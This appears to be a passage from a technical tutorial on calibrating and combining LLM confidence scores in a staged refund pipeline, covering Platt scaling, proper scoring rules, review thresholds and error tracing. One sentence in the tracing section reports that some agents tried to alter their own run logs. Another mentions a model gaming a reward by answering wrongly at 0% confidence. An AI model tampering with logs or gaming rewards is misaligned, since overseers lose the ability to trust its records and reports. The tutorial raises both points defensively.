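| Stated confidence | Clauses | Right | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 80% |

On a graph of stated confidence against actual accuracy, both points fall below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident. The usual correction is *Platt scaling*. It turns a stated probability p into log odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), applies a straight line, and turns the result back into a probability:

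corrected probability = σ(a × logit(p) + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The log odds of 99% and 90% are 4.60 and 2.20. They need to become 2.94 and 1.39, the log odds of 95% and 80%. The slope a is therefore (2.94 − 1.39) / (4.60 − 2.20) = 0.65, and b is 1.39 − 0.65 × 2.20 = −0.04. The line passes through both points because there are only two confidence levels; with more, logistic regression finds the a and b that make the marked results most likely. The formula also applies to confidence levels missing from the sample, so a stated 95% would become about 87%.

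The second half shows whether the correction works on other clauses:

| Stated | Corrected | Clauses | Right | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 395 | 373 | 94.4% |
| 90% | 80% | 105 | 87 | 82.9% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.051 to 0.011. It would have fallen to exactly zero on the first half, which was used for fitting, so a test on that half can't show whether the correction works on new data. A team with fewer marks can divide them into ten parts and correct each part with a line fitted to the other nine.

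*Temperature scaling* is a simpler correction that only divides the log odds by a number T, so it can never move a confidence figure from one side of 50% to the other. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, compared it with Platt scaling on eleven small models, using 200 marked answers per task. Gemma3-1B answered only 25.5% of a set of science questions correctly but was highly confident, with an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling lowered this to 0.262 and Platt scaling to 0.030. Fitting can make calibration worse when a model is already well calibrated. Platt scaling raised Qwen2.5-14B's ECE on the same questions from 0.023 to 0.033.

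### Why rescaling can't repair the ranking

As long as a is positive, Platt scaling keeps the outputs in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. For the 500 test clauses, it is 0.63 before and after the correction. Gemma3-1B's AUROC was 0.516, so although its corrected figures were accurate on average, they were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Fitting a separate correction for each group of cases can change how cases from different groups rank against each other. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fitted Platt scaling separately for each of seven models and each subject area, but no AUROC changed by more than 0.003. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes separate fits for clusters of similar cases within one task. Each cluster then needs its own marked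 outputs.

The *Brier score* reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right output as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration error here is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, and uncertainty depends only on the stage's overall accuracy. The score is calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty, which for the test clauses is 0.0027 − 0.0022 + 0.0736 = 0.0741. The correction reduces the calibration error to 0.0002 and doesn't change the other two terms, so the score falls to 0.0716. Assigning 92% confidence to every clause would score 0.0736, slightly better than the model's uncorrected score.

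### A separate fit for each stage

The same model can need very different corrections for different tasks. Shen found that the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. These temperatures would change a stated confidence of 90% to about 91% on the science questions and 56% on TruthfulQA. The median stated confidence of all eleven models was between 80% and 100% on both tasks, however often they were right, so a harder stage will usually need a larger correction.

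Gates also change the accuracy that a confidence figure corresponds to. Suppose the stage 2 gate accepts 95% of right clauses and 30% of wrong ones at both confidence levels. Of the 400 clauses marked 99% in the first half, it accepts 361 right ones and 6 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 95% to 98.4%. For those marked 90%, accuracy rises from 80% to 92.7%. Corrected figures of 95% and 80% would therefore be too low after the gate. Because the gate's acceptance rates are the same at both levels, the slope stays the same and b rises by ln(0.95 / 0.30), or 1.15. A real gate may accept a larger share of the wrong clauses marked 99% than of those marked 90%, which would change the slope too.

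An earlier gate can have a similar effect. If the gate after stage 1 sends rambling letters to a person, stage 2 receives mostly clear ones and may be right more often at every confidence level. The shop should therefore collect marks with all the earlier gates running. If it uses a stage's confidence figure only after that stage's own gate, it should fit the correction to outputs that passed that gate.

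Trained scorers have a related problem when the histories they receive in use differ from those in training. Mavi and colleagues trained theirs to score each step after replacing any errors in the earlier steps with the correct answers, but in use the scorers received the model's own earlier answers. On a set of conversations averaging 13.5 questions, the model answered 81.2% of questions correctly but got every answer right in only 16.1% of conversations, so most of the histories contained at least one error. The best scorer still reached an AUROC of 0.952, but Mavi and colleagues didn't measure how much the mismatch affected performance. Training on uncorrected histories would avoid the mismatch.

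Once each stage has its own correction, the shop can compare a confidence score from stage 1 with one from stage 2. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) makes the same point about scores from different models.

### Training a model to give better figures

A correction works on whatever figure the model gives. A team that can train its own model may be able to improve the figure itself, provided that the training rewards honest probabilities. The Brier score does this. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected penalty is

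p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q = p. A measure with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. The absolute difference between confidence and result is not a proper scoring rule. For an answer that is right 80% of the time, stating 80% would give an average penalty of 0.32 and stating 100% only 0.20, so the model would learn to overstate its confidence.

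*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on factual questions with a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. This reward is a one-point bonus for being right, minus the Brier penalty. Without the bonus, a model could answer wrongly on purpose, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

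Models can also learn to judge their confidence from their own right and wrong answers. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) had each model answer every training question ten times, then trained it to state the share of right answers as its confidence. *EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) trained the model on its right answers to teach it to solve problems, and on both right and wrong answers to teach it to judge whether an answer is correct.

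A model has different information before and after it works on a problem. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, therefore trained models to state their confidence twice. The target for the first figure was the share of several attempts at the question that succeeded. The target for the second was whether this particular answer was right. These are results from the three studies, before and after training, with the second figure used for CALIBER:

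| Study and model | Problems | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | Like the training data | 0.207 → 0.057 | 0.51 → 0.81 |
| | New (MATH-500) | 0.473 → 0.178 | 0.50 → 0.63 |
| Yeom and colleagues, Qwen-3-8B | Like the training data | 0.196 → 0.131 | 0.73 → 0.80 |
| | New (GSM8K) | 0.215 → 0.364 | 0.65 → 0.72 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter model | Like the training data | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.64 → 0.81 |
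| | New (TriviaQA) | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.76 → 0.81 |

Unlike Platt scaling, training also improved the ranking. On GSM8K, a new task, Yeom and colleagues found that the model got better at ranking its answers, but its confidence figures became less accurate. Platt scaling could correct those figures with some marked GSM8K answers.

The benefit of asking twice is less certain than the table suggests. For the 7-billion-parameter model, CALIBER's ECE was 52.5% lower than that of the best method with one confidence figure. For a 30-billion-parameter model, CALIBER's ECE was 0.022, compared with 0.027 for a single-figure method that ranked answers slightly better. Finlay and colleagues also chose which version of each model to report using the same problems they reported results on, which may make those results look too good. Their best evidence is that both models had a higher ECE on all three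 sets of new questions when the two targets were swapped.

### Changing the request

Most developers can't train the model they use, but they can change how they ask it for a confidence figure, as Hsiao did by adding a warning about past overconfidence.

A finer confidence scale may also help, though the available comparison used trained models. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* trained Qwen3-8B with four scales. Average ECE fell from 0.159 with "low", "medium" and "high" to 0.141 with digits from 0 to 9, 0.121 with steps of five percentage points and 0.086 with steps of one point. A preparatory stage had first taught the model to use the whole scale. Without that stage, steps of one point were no better than steps of five.

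Asking for the confidence figure before the reasoning can lower accuracy, which is another reason to ask for it after the answer. When Jang and colleagues put the request first, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell below that of the untrained model.

The model can also rate the same answer several times. *Enhancing Confidence Estimation in Telco LLMs via Twin-Pass CoT-Ensembling* (Saenko, Gajjar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice telecommunications questions, using Gemma-3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In the baseline, the model reasoned, answered and rated its confidence from 1 to 5 in one call, and nearly all its ratings were 4 or 5. In the new method, the same model examined that reasoning and rated it again in separate calls, and a program averaged the ratings.

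ECE fell by between 17% and 88%. The 88% drop was measured on only 150 questions, and its starting ECE of 0.800 is hard to reconcile with ratings of 4 or 5 and an accuracy of 69%. On the largest set, with 10,000 questions, ECE fell from 0.314 to 0.244. Saenko and colleagues recommend automatically accepting answers with an average rating of at least 4.5. For the 12-billion-parameter model, 73% of those answers were right, compared with about 70% of all its answers, so the rating adds little. The experiment changed the prompt, the number of calls and the number of ratings together, so it can't show which of them helped.

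### A scorer that reads the model's internal state

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, trained a small scorer for gemma-2-2b-it. It takes the 2,304 numbers in the model's last layer at the final token of the answer and combines them into one probability by logistic regression. They trained it on about 75,000 automatically marked answers and tested it on 10,705 others, nearly all of them to questions about a given passage. The last column shows the largest share of answers that a threshold on each score could accept while keeping 95% of the accepted answers right:

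| Source of the figure | AUROC | ECE before → after Platt scaling | Brier score after | Accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer on internal state | 0.88 | 0.22 → 0.006 | 0.09 | 62.1% |
| Best scorer on text alone | 0.80 | 0.30 → 0.01 | 0.10 | 22.7% |
| Log probability of the answer | 0.80 | 0.11 → 0.01 | 0.10 | 15.4% |
| Same model as judge | 0.72 | 0.07 → 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 → 0.009 | 0.15 | 0% |

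Before rescaling, a developer who looked only at ECE would have picked stated confidence over the internal scorer. After rescaling, all the methods were well calibrated, and the remaining differences came from how well they ranked the answers.

Log probability had an AUROC of 0.80 when it used only the tokens in the answer field, but 0.64 when averaged over the whole JSON output. Recording a stage's result in a named field makes it easy to select only the answer tokens.

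Part of the scorer's original calibration error came from how the answers were marked. The training questions had one accepted answer each, while the test questions often had several, so the scorer had learned a stricter standard. When Alves and Vermeersch marked the test answers by the stricter rule, the squared calibration error fell by about half. They work for the consultancy that funded the study. They tested only one small model, and a stronger one might be much better at judging or rating its own answers. With a closed commercial model, the shop would have to use the text-only version or, where available, log probabilities.

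### Where calibration breaks

*New kinds of input* are the most common problem. On six sets of questions that Alves and Vermeersch hadn't used in training, the internal scorer's average AUROC was still 0.82, but the share of answers it could accept at 95% accuracy fell from 62.1% to 20.7%. The model's own accuracy also fell, from 81% to 65%. Finlay and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model answered only 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and its confidence was still off by about 30 percentage points after training.

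A small number of new marks can repair the calibration. In *Pinocchio* (2026), which describes a trained scorer for closed models, about 100 marked answers from an unfamiliar subject area reduced ECE from 0.271 to 0.050, but they didn't restore the scorer's lost ability to rank answers. A new policy clause or a holiday season with many gift returns could make an old correction wrong even if the prompt and the model stay the same. The shop's random reviews of accepted clauses can also reveal such a change.

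A correction is hard to fit when errors are rare. Stage 3 is right 98% of the time, so 200 marked outputs would include only about four errors. If the sample had no errors, logistic regression would have no finite solution. Even if all 100 outputs at the top confidence level were right, the true accuracy could still be 97%.

Having few labels is a problem even where errors are common. The 80% accuracy for stage 2's less confident clauses comes from 100 outputs, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%. The shop could label every low-confidence clause and one in ten of the rest, counting each of the sampled ones ten times in the fit. This would make the estimate more precise for low-confidence clauses but not for confident ones, where an unnoticed mistake is most likely to reach a customer.

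Confidence figures can stay bunched together even after training designed to fix this. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three models without such training stated a confidence below 50% in under 5% of their responses. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with the same reward formula as Guo and colleagues, ECE fell but the ranking didn't improve. The model rarely stated a low figure, so it rarely received a reward for one. They then added the preparatory stage, which used examples with targets spread evenly across the scale. This lowered the ECE after reward training from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86, averaged over eight sets of mathematics problems.

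If stage 2 writes 99% beside every clause, Platt scaling can only replace it with another single number, such as 92%, which still doesn't distinguish between the clauses. Since the shop can't train the model, it would need a different source of confidence scores, such as agreement between samples or a scorer trained on its own marked clauses.

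## Combining stage confidences and acting on them

Each of the four stages produces a calibrated confidence figure for every letter. The refund shop has to combine these figures into one estimate of how likely the refund is to be right, and then decide whether to send the refund or have a person look at it first.

### Why confidence points don't add up

The DZone article by ganesh s reaches its 98.6% confidence in a mathematics answer by adding 25 points for matching the problem to a formula, 30 for applying the formula, 25 for checking each operation and 18.6 for checking that the answer is reasonable. Its second example, for science questions, has four checkpoints worth 20 points each and one worth 15, for a total of 95%.

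The points can't be the probabilities that the steps are right, because four independent steps with those probabilities would all be right only 0.35% of the time. They don't work as portions of certainty either, because another 20-point checkpoint would bring the mathematics total to 118.6%. A solution that used the wrong formula but passed the other three checkpoints would score 73.6%, although its answer would almost certainly be wrong. Every solution that passes all four gets the same 98.6%, so the total can't help anyone decide which of them to review.

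Evidence does add up in log odds. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule that each independent vote on an answer adds a fixed amount to the log odds. The same rule works for gates. A pass at the stage 2 gate adds 1.15, calculated from the gate's measured acceptance rates. The gain in percentage points depends on the starting probability. The same pass would raise confidence in a stage that was right half the time by 26 points, but it raises confidence in stage 2 by only five.

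### Product, minimum and last figure

On average, the chance that all four refund stages are right is between 82% and 92%, and it is 83.1% if their errors are independent. The same arithmetic works for a single letter:

| | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|
| Stage figures | 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 99%, 90%, 99%, 99% |
| Product | 81.5% | 87.3% |
| Minimum | 95% | 90% |
| Last stage | 95% | 99% |
| Possible range for all four being right | 80% to 95% | 87% to 90% |

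The product favours letter B and the minimum favours letter A. The minimum is the highest possible chance that all four stages are right, because they can't all be right more often than the weakest one is. The lowest possible chance is 100% minus the sum of the four chances of error. Both limits assume that each stage's figure is still accurate for letters with the same four figures, which calibrating each stage separately doesn't guarantee. Stage 4's figure is the least useful here. That stage only writes the reply, so its 99% for letter B mostly reflects whether the reply is well written.

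Papers on AI agents use several of these rules. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) compares the average, minimum, first and last confidence, while *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the last, average and minimum. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a geometric mean as its "product". This works for ranking runs of different lengths, but it isn't the chance of success. Ten stages at 95% have a geometric mean of 95%, but if their errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time.

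The true product can also be wrong when every stage is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that depend on the same coin. If both succeed on heads, each has a 50% chance and the product is 25%, but both succeed half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the product is still 25% and they never both succeed. For two stages with accuracies p₁ and p₂ and a correlation r between their results, the chance that both are right is

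p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For the shop's first two stages, this is 87.4% with no correlation and 89.2% with a correlation of 0.3. With more than two stages, pairwise correlations aren't enough to determine the answer.

Multiplying the stages' accuracies gives the exact overall accuracy if the shop measures each stage only on letters that all the earlier stages got right. Suppose that out of 1,000 letters, stage 1 is wrong on 50, stage 2 would be wrong on 80 even with correct facts, and 30 of these are the same letters. Stage 2 is then right on 900 of the 950 letters that stage 1 got right, or 94.7%. Multiplying 95% by 94.7% gives 90%, the actual share that both stages get right. Multiplying by stage 2's overall 92% instead gives 87.4%. Lin and colleagues point out that the first calculation is correct however the errors are related. Each later stage is measured on fewer letters, but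 that matters little with four stages.

Overconfidence makes the product of a model's own confidence figures too high, while clustered mistakes make it too low, so the two errors partly cancel. On short chains of questions, Lin and colleagues found that overconfidence was the larger problem. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks with up to 50 steps per run, clustering also mattered, since even the product of the steps' measured accuracies was too low for all but the shortest runs.

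They also tested the product on 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had up to six steps, and at each one it stated its confidence in that step and in its eventual answer. The running product of the step confidences only weakly predicted which runs would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.63, and its ECE was 0.084. The model's confidence in its eventual answer did slightly worse on both measures, at 0.59 and 0.125. A formula that used only the current step number had the lowest AUROC, 0.56, but was the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.046.

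### Fitting a model to the figures

The shop can use marked results to set how much each figure counts, instead of choosing a rule. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a logistic regression to predict whether an agent's run would succeed. Its 48 inputs describe the log probabilities in the run, including how they change between steps and how much they vary within a step. The agents ran on models that return log probabilities, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B.

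On GPQA, the version that kept only the most useful inputs had an ECE of 0.102 and an AUROC of 0.706, compared with 0.424 and 0.614 for the average log probability of the last step. Temperature scaling alone lowered the last-step ECE to 0.139, so most of the improvement in ECE didn't require 48 inputs, although the higher AUROC did require the extra information.

Training took only a few hundred marked runs, but the trained model didn't always work on other datasets. A model trained on SimpleQA did at least as well on HotpotQA as one trained on HotpotQA itself. A model trained on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro had an expected calibration error of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, compared with 0.031 for a model trained on that set.

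For the refund shop, a much smaller model would be enough. It could predict whether the final refund was right from the log odds of the four stage figures. That is a better target than whether every stage was right, because some stage errors don't change the refund. But this model would require fitting five numbers, and 200 marked letters would contain only about 34 wrong refunds. It would be safer to start by multiplying the four figures and applying Platt scaling to the product, which requires fitting only two numbers and corrects for average overconfidence and average clustering together.

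### Scoring each step or the whole run

A different option is to skip the combining and ask for one score for the whole run. Mavi and colleagues compared this with scoring each step, using a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B that solved GSM8K problems with a calculator and answered questions in CoQA, a set of conversations about short texts. In the step-by-step version, one doubtful step was enough to flag the run. These are the AUROCs for detecting runs with an error:

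| Scorer | GSM8K, whole run | GSM8K, each step | CoQA, whole run | CoQA, each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained scorer | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| Stated confidence | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
| Scorer on activations | 0.608 | 0.750 | 0.792 | 0.919 |

Scoring each step was better for every method on CoQA, where a single score has to cover an average of 13.5 separate questions per conversation. On GSM8K, it made GPT-4.1-mini much worse. Mavi and colleagues don't explain the drop. One plausible reason is that a solution has about five steps, so a judge that occasionally flags a correct step has about five chances to reject a correct solution. GPT-4.1-mini may also judge a calculation better when it is given the steps that follow.

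The two approaches also detect different faults. Of the 60 GSM8K runs that reached the right answer through a wrong step, the trained scorer flagged 60% when it scored each step and 37% when it scored the whole run. In one of these runs, the model assumed, without support from the problem, that two people were 5 and 15 years old, but its answer was still right because it depended only on the sum of their ages. If only the final answer matters, the trained scorer does equally well either way, with an AUROC of 0.87. A shop that has to justify its refunds to an auditor would also want to catch the unsupported step.

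The formula printed by Mavi and colleagues doesn't match the rule they describe. They define p as the probability that a response is *incorrect* and say that a run can be flagged if any step's score exceeds a threshold, but the formula takes the minimum of the scores. For letter B, the four chances of error are 1%, 10%, 1% and 1%, so the minimum is 1%, which would hide the problem with stage 2. The rule needs the maximum chance of error, or equivalently the minimum confidence.

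Their CoQA results also suggest that errors cluster in some conversations and leave others without a mistake. The model answered 81.2% of questions correctly, so if errors were independent and every conversation had 13.5 questions, about 6% of conversations would have no mistakes. The actual share was 16.1%. Differences in conversation length can produce part of this gap. If half the conversations had 7 questions and half had 20, independent errors would leave 12% of them without a mistake.

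### When the last figure works best

For agents that choose their own steps, the last confidence figure can be much better than a combination of the figures from every step. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters answer difficult research questions by searching the web. The models could make up to 80 searches and page visits per question, and they stated their confidence at each step. The last figure had an average AUROC of 0.84 across the 15 pairings of model and question set, compared with 0.71 for the average of all the figures and 0.69 for the minimum. Logistic regression and another trained classifier, given stated confidence and four measures based on token probabilities, didn't beat stated confidence alone.

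The earlier figures predicted the outcome poorly. Among runs of at least 11 steps, the AUROC was 0.85 at the end, but no measure exceeded 0.60 halfway through or reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through. Stated confidence averaged 77% at the halfway point, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

Li and colleagues attribute this to *path switching*. An agent often abandons one line of search and starts another, so its confidence in the first is weak evidence about the final answer. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% confidence, and changed direction twice while its confidence fell to 55%. The last change led it to the right person, and it finished at 95%. On BrowseComp, one of the three question sets, 87% of runs contained at least one detectable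 switch, and the average was 8.5.

The explanation fits the data reasonably well. For BrowseComp questions of medium difficulty, GLM-4.7's confidence had an AUROC of 0.54 just before the last switch and 0.82 five steps after it. But those later steps are also closer to the end, when the agent has gathered more evidence, so the comparison can't fully separate the two causes.

The gap between 77% and 31% needs more caution because the two percentages describe different events. In the main experiments, Li and colleagues asked the model at each search how likely that step was to find relevant information, and a search can easily be useful in a run that later fails. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, they also tried two prompts that asked about the final answer. The early figures still ranked runs poorly, so that finding doesn't depend on the wording, but the size of the overconfidence might.

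### Do these results apply to fixed stages?

The refund pipeline can't switch paths this way. A wrong clause at stage 2 usually leads to a wrong refund, so low confidence at that stage should still count through the final stage.

The nearest evidence comes from TerminalBench, where agents work on a computer's command line and their early actions leave lasting changes. Switches were less common there, at about two per run. For three models, the AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end. Li and colleagues didn't test fixed stages, which are probably more like TerminalBench than like web research.

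The last figure also means something different in the two settings. A research agent's last step has the whole search in its context and answers the original question. The shop's stage 4 may have only an amount and a reason. To get a comparable figure, the shop would need one more call that receives the letter, the policy and the proposed refund, and estimates the chance that the refund is right. The shop could then add this estimate to the fitted model and keep it only if predictions on new letters improve.

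Retries bring back a little path switching. If the gate rejects clause 4 and the second attempt picks clause 5, the confidence in clause 4 should no longer count towards the total, but the number of rejections is still worth keeping as a separate input. Li and colleagues found something similar when they used GLM-5.1 to monitor GLM-4.7's searches for signs of trouble such as repeated failures. Halfway through, the warnings had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence.

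### Hard letters and bad attempts

A low confidence figure could mean that the letter is hard or that this attempt has gone wrong, and a retry is likely to help only in the second case. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separated the two causes by having an agent attempt the same tasks several times.

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld with a reward for accurately stating, at every step, the chance that the attempt would succeed. All four versions of the reward raised the AUROC over the first three steps, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. But when Hathidara compared only successful and failed attempts at the *same* task, the AUROC showed no clear improvement, at 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after. The agent had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but apparently not at recognising which attempts at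 a given task would fail. Only 7 to 13 tasks had both outcomes before and after training, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain.

In TextWorld, another text game, training did improve the comparison between attempts at the same task, but only during the first few steps. Training also made the agent more likely to state a figure in the required format, and Hathidara couldn't separate that effect from better judgement.

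Two other results show that confidence figures can easily look better than they are. On ALFWorld, ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but the average stated confidence also fell, from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, so much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. In the second result, a rule that scored each step only by how early it came had an AUROC of 0.82 over all steps, higher than the untrained agent's 0.74. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so a late step alone suggests failure. The rule was useless within the first three steps, which is why Hathidara reports those separately.

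The shop can run the same test on its own pipeline by processing each marked letter, say, ten times and picking out the letters that got both right and wrong refunds. If the right refunds don't have higher confidence figures than the wrong ones for the same letter, a low figure is a reason to send the letter to a person rather than run it again.

### Setting the review threshold

The shop's costs determine which letters a person should review. Suppose a review costs $4 and a wrong refund costs $60, counting the money, the time spent correcting it and the annoyed customer. If p is the chance that the refund is right, sending it without review costs an average of (1 − p) × $60. Assuming that the reviewer always finds and corrects the mistake, a review is worthwhile when

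(1 − p) × 60 > 4, or p < 1 − 4/60 = 93.3%

This is a version of a rule that Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that can decline to answer. The threshold doesn't depend on the model or its overall accuracy.

By this rule, the shop should review both letters in the earlier table. Letter B needs a review however the stages' errors are related, because the top of its range is 90%, which is below 93.3%. If a letter's figures were 99.5%, 99%, 99.5% and 99.5%, the bottom of its range would be 97.5%, and the shop could send the refund. The shop needs to estimate how much the errors cluster only for letters like A, whose range includes 93.3%. The product of letter A's figures is 81.5%, so a review is the sensible choice unless the shop has evidence that nearly all the errors coincide.

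Average accuracies are no use for this decision. If stages 1, 3 and 4 always reported their averages of 95%, 98% and 97%, the product couldn't exceed 90.3% even with a perfect stage 2, and the shop would review every letter. To avoid that, it needs better stages or figures that vary with the difficulty of the letter. Suppose the combined figure divides 1,000 letters into 600 with a 97% chance of being right and 400 with a 62% chance, for an overall accuracy of 83%:

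| Policy | Reviews | Wrong refunds sent | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | 0 | 170 | $10,200 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | $4,000 |
| Review below 93.3% | 400 | 18 | $2,680 |

The saving depends on calibration as well as ranking. If the combined figure were 95% for the second group instead of 62%, the shop would send everything and pay $10,200, even though the figure still ranked the groups correctly. Choosing the threshold directly from marked results, as Qi and colleagues did for VERDI, avoids this problem, but that threshold doesn't adjust when costs change.

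Reviewers are less reliable than the formula assumes. If they catch 80% of wrong refunds, a review prevents an average loss of $48 per wrong refund instead of $60, and the threshold falls to 91.7%. If they also turn 1% of right refunds into wrong ones, it falls to 90.5%. The cost of an error affects the threshold more than reviewer reliability does. A wrong refund for a sofa might cost $600, which raises the threshold to 99.3% under the original formula, so the shop should calculate the threshold from the amount at stake in each letter.

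The shop can also respond to a low figure with something other than a review. Lin and colleagues recommend comparing the expected result of each available action with that of carrying on, because two runs with the same risk may differ in how much an intervention would help. Suppose a refund has an 80% chance of being right and an expected loss of $12. A perfect review costs $4 and removes that loss, for a net saving of $8. If a new attempt costs almost nothing, corrects 20% of wrong refunds and spoils 3% of right ones, it saves (0.20 × 0.20 − 0.80 × 0.03) × $60, or about $1. If the refund instead had a 95% chance of being right, the review would cost $1 more than it saved and the new attempt would lose about $1, so the shop should send the refund without either.

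Timing affects these comparisons too. In web research, Li and colleagues found that restarting a finished run with low final confidence gave better accuracy than interrupting runs along the way, for a similar number of steps. At the halfway point, 64% of the runs with a confidence below 90% later failed, hardly more than the 62% of all runs that failed. At the end, 88% of the runs below the same threshold had failed, and these made up 76% of all failures. Waiting did little harm because searching the web changes nothing outside the run. The refund shop can also wait until stage 4 has drafted the reply, since the extra calls cost much less than a review, but it has to decide before the program sends the money.

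## Tracing an error to its stage

Suppose the shop refunds $80 for the opened lamp and learns a week later that the right amount was $68. Every stage's output had passed its gate, and the combined confidence was above the review threshold. To find out which stage to fix, the shop needs a trace complete enough to repeat the run.

### What the trace must hold

| Stored item | Example for the lamp | What it lets the shop do |
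|---|---|---|
| Original input | The letter, and the policy in force that day | Tell a misreading from a later change of policy |
| Full request to each stage | Instruction, handoff and any attached conversation | See exactly what the stage had in its context |
| Versions and settings | Model, prompt, code, temperature, reasoning setting | Run the same stage again |
| Lookups | The order record that the database returned | Rule out bad data |
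| Raw response and handoff | The model's text, and the fields the program took from it | Tell a model error from a parsing error |
| Check results | The gate accepted clause 4 | Find false acceptances |
| Confidence | Stated 99%, corrected 95% | Refit the correction |
| Retries | A rejected attempt and the reason | Spot outputs that passed only after several tries |

The program should store the text of each prompt as well as its name, because someone may edit a prompt and keep the name. It should also store the exact model version, since a provider can move a general model name to a new version.

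Even with all of this, calling a model again may produce a different output. To replay a run, the program therefore reuses the stored outputs up to a chosen stage, which reproduces that part exactly, and makes new calls from there on.

The program should write the trace and give the model no way to edit it. OpenAI has reported that some of its agents tried to alter their own run logs, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技. A refund stage is unlikely to do this, but preventing it takes no extra work.

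### Replacing one output at a time

To find the fault, the shop replaces one stage's output with the correct one, runs the later stages, and sees whether the refund comes out right. These are the results for two possible causes of the $80 refund:

| Output replaced | Stage 1 recorded the box as unopened | Stage 2 chose clause 4 for an open box |
|---|---|---|
| None | $80 | $80 |
| Stage 1 | $68 | $80 |
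| Stage 2 | $68 | $68 |
| Stage 3 | $68 | $68 |

If there is only one fault, it is in the earliest stage where substituting the correct output fixes the refund. Correcting a later stage's output also fixes the refund, because a correct clause masks any earlier error. A team that tested stage 2 first would therefore blame it in both cases, even though in the left-hand column stage 2 picked the right clause for the facts it received.

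Each row needs several runs, including the row with nothing replaced. Suppose stage 2 received the right facts and wrongly picked clause 4, but correctly picks clause 5 in eight of ten new runs on the same input. A single run with a new output from stage 1 would then probably give the correct refund of $68, even though stage 1 didn't cause the mistake. If the refund is right about eight times in ten with or without the replacement, the mistake was an unlucky sample at stage 2.

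The replacement should also look like the stage's usual output. If a person writes a more detailed handoff than stage 1 ever does, the extra detail may be what fixes the refund. In that case, the shop should change the handoff rather than look for a misreading.

### Two faults in one run

Now suppose stage 1 wrongly records the box as unopened and stage 3 wrongly adds the $10 for delivery, so the customer gets $90. Correcting only stage 1's output gives ($80 + $10) × 0.85 = $76.50, which is still wrong. Correcting only stage 3's output gives $68, the right refund. Under the rule for a single fault, we would fix only stage 3. Stage 1's error would remain, and the next customer with an opened box would get too much.

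The shop can find both faults by working forward and correcting each output before passing it on. Stage 1 gets the box wrong, so a person corrects that output. Stage 2 then correctly picks clause 5. Stage 3 receives the right clause and price but still returns $76.50, so it also has a fault.

This can miss a fault that appears only after an earlier error. If stage 3 adds delivery only under clause 4, it will look fine when given clause 5. The shop should also judge each stage on the input it received in the original run, where stage 3 received clause 4 and a price of $80 and returned $90.

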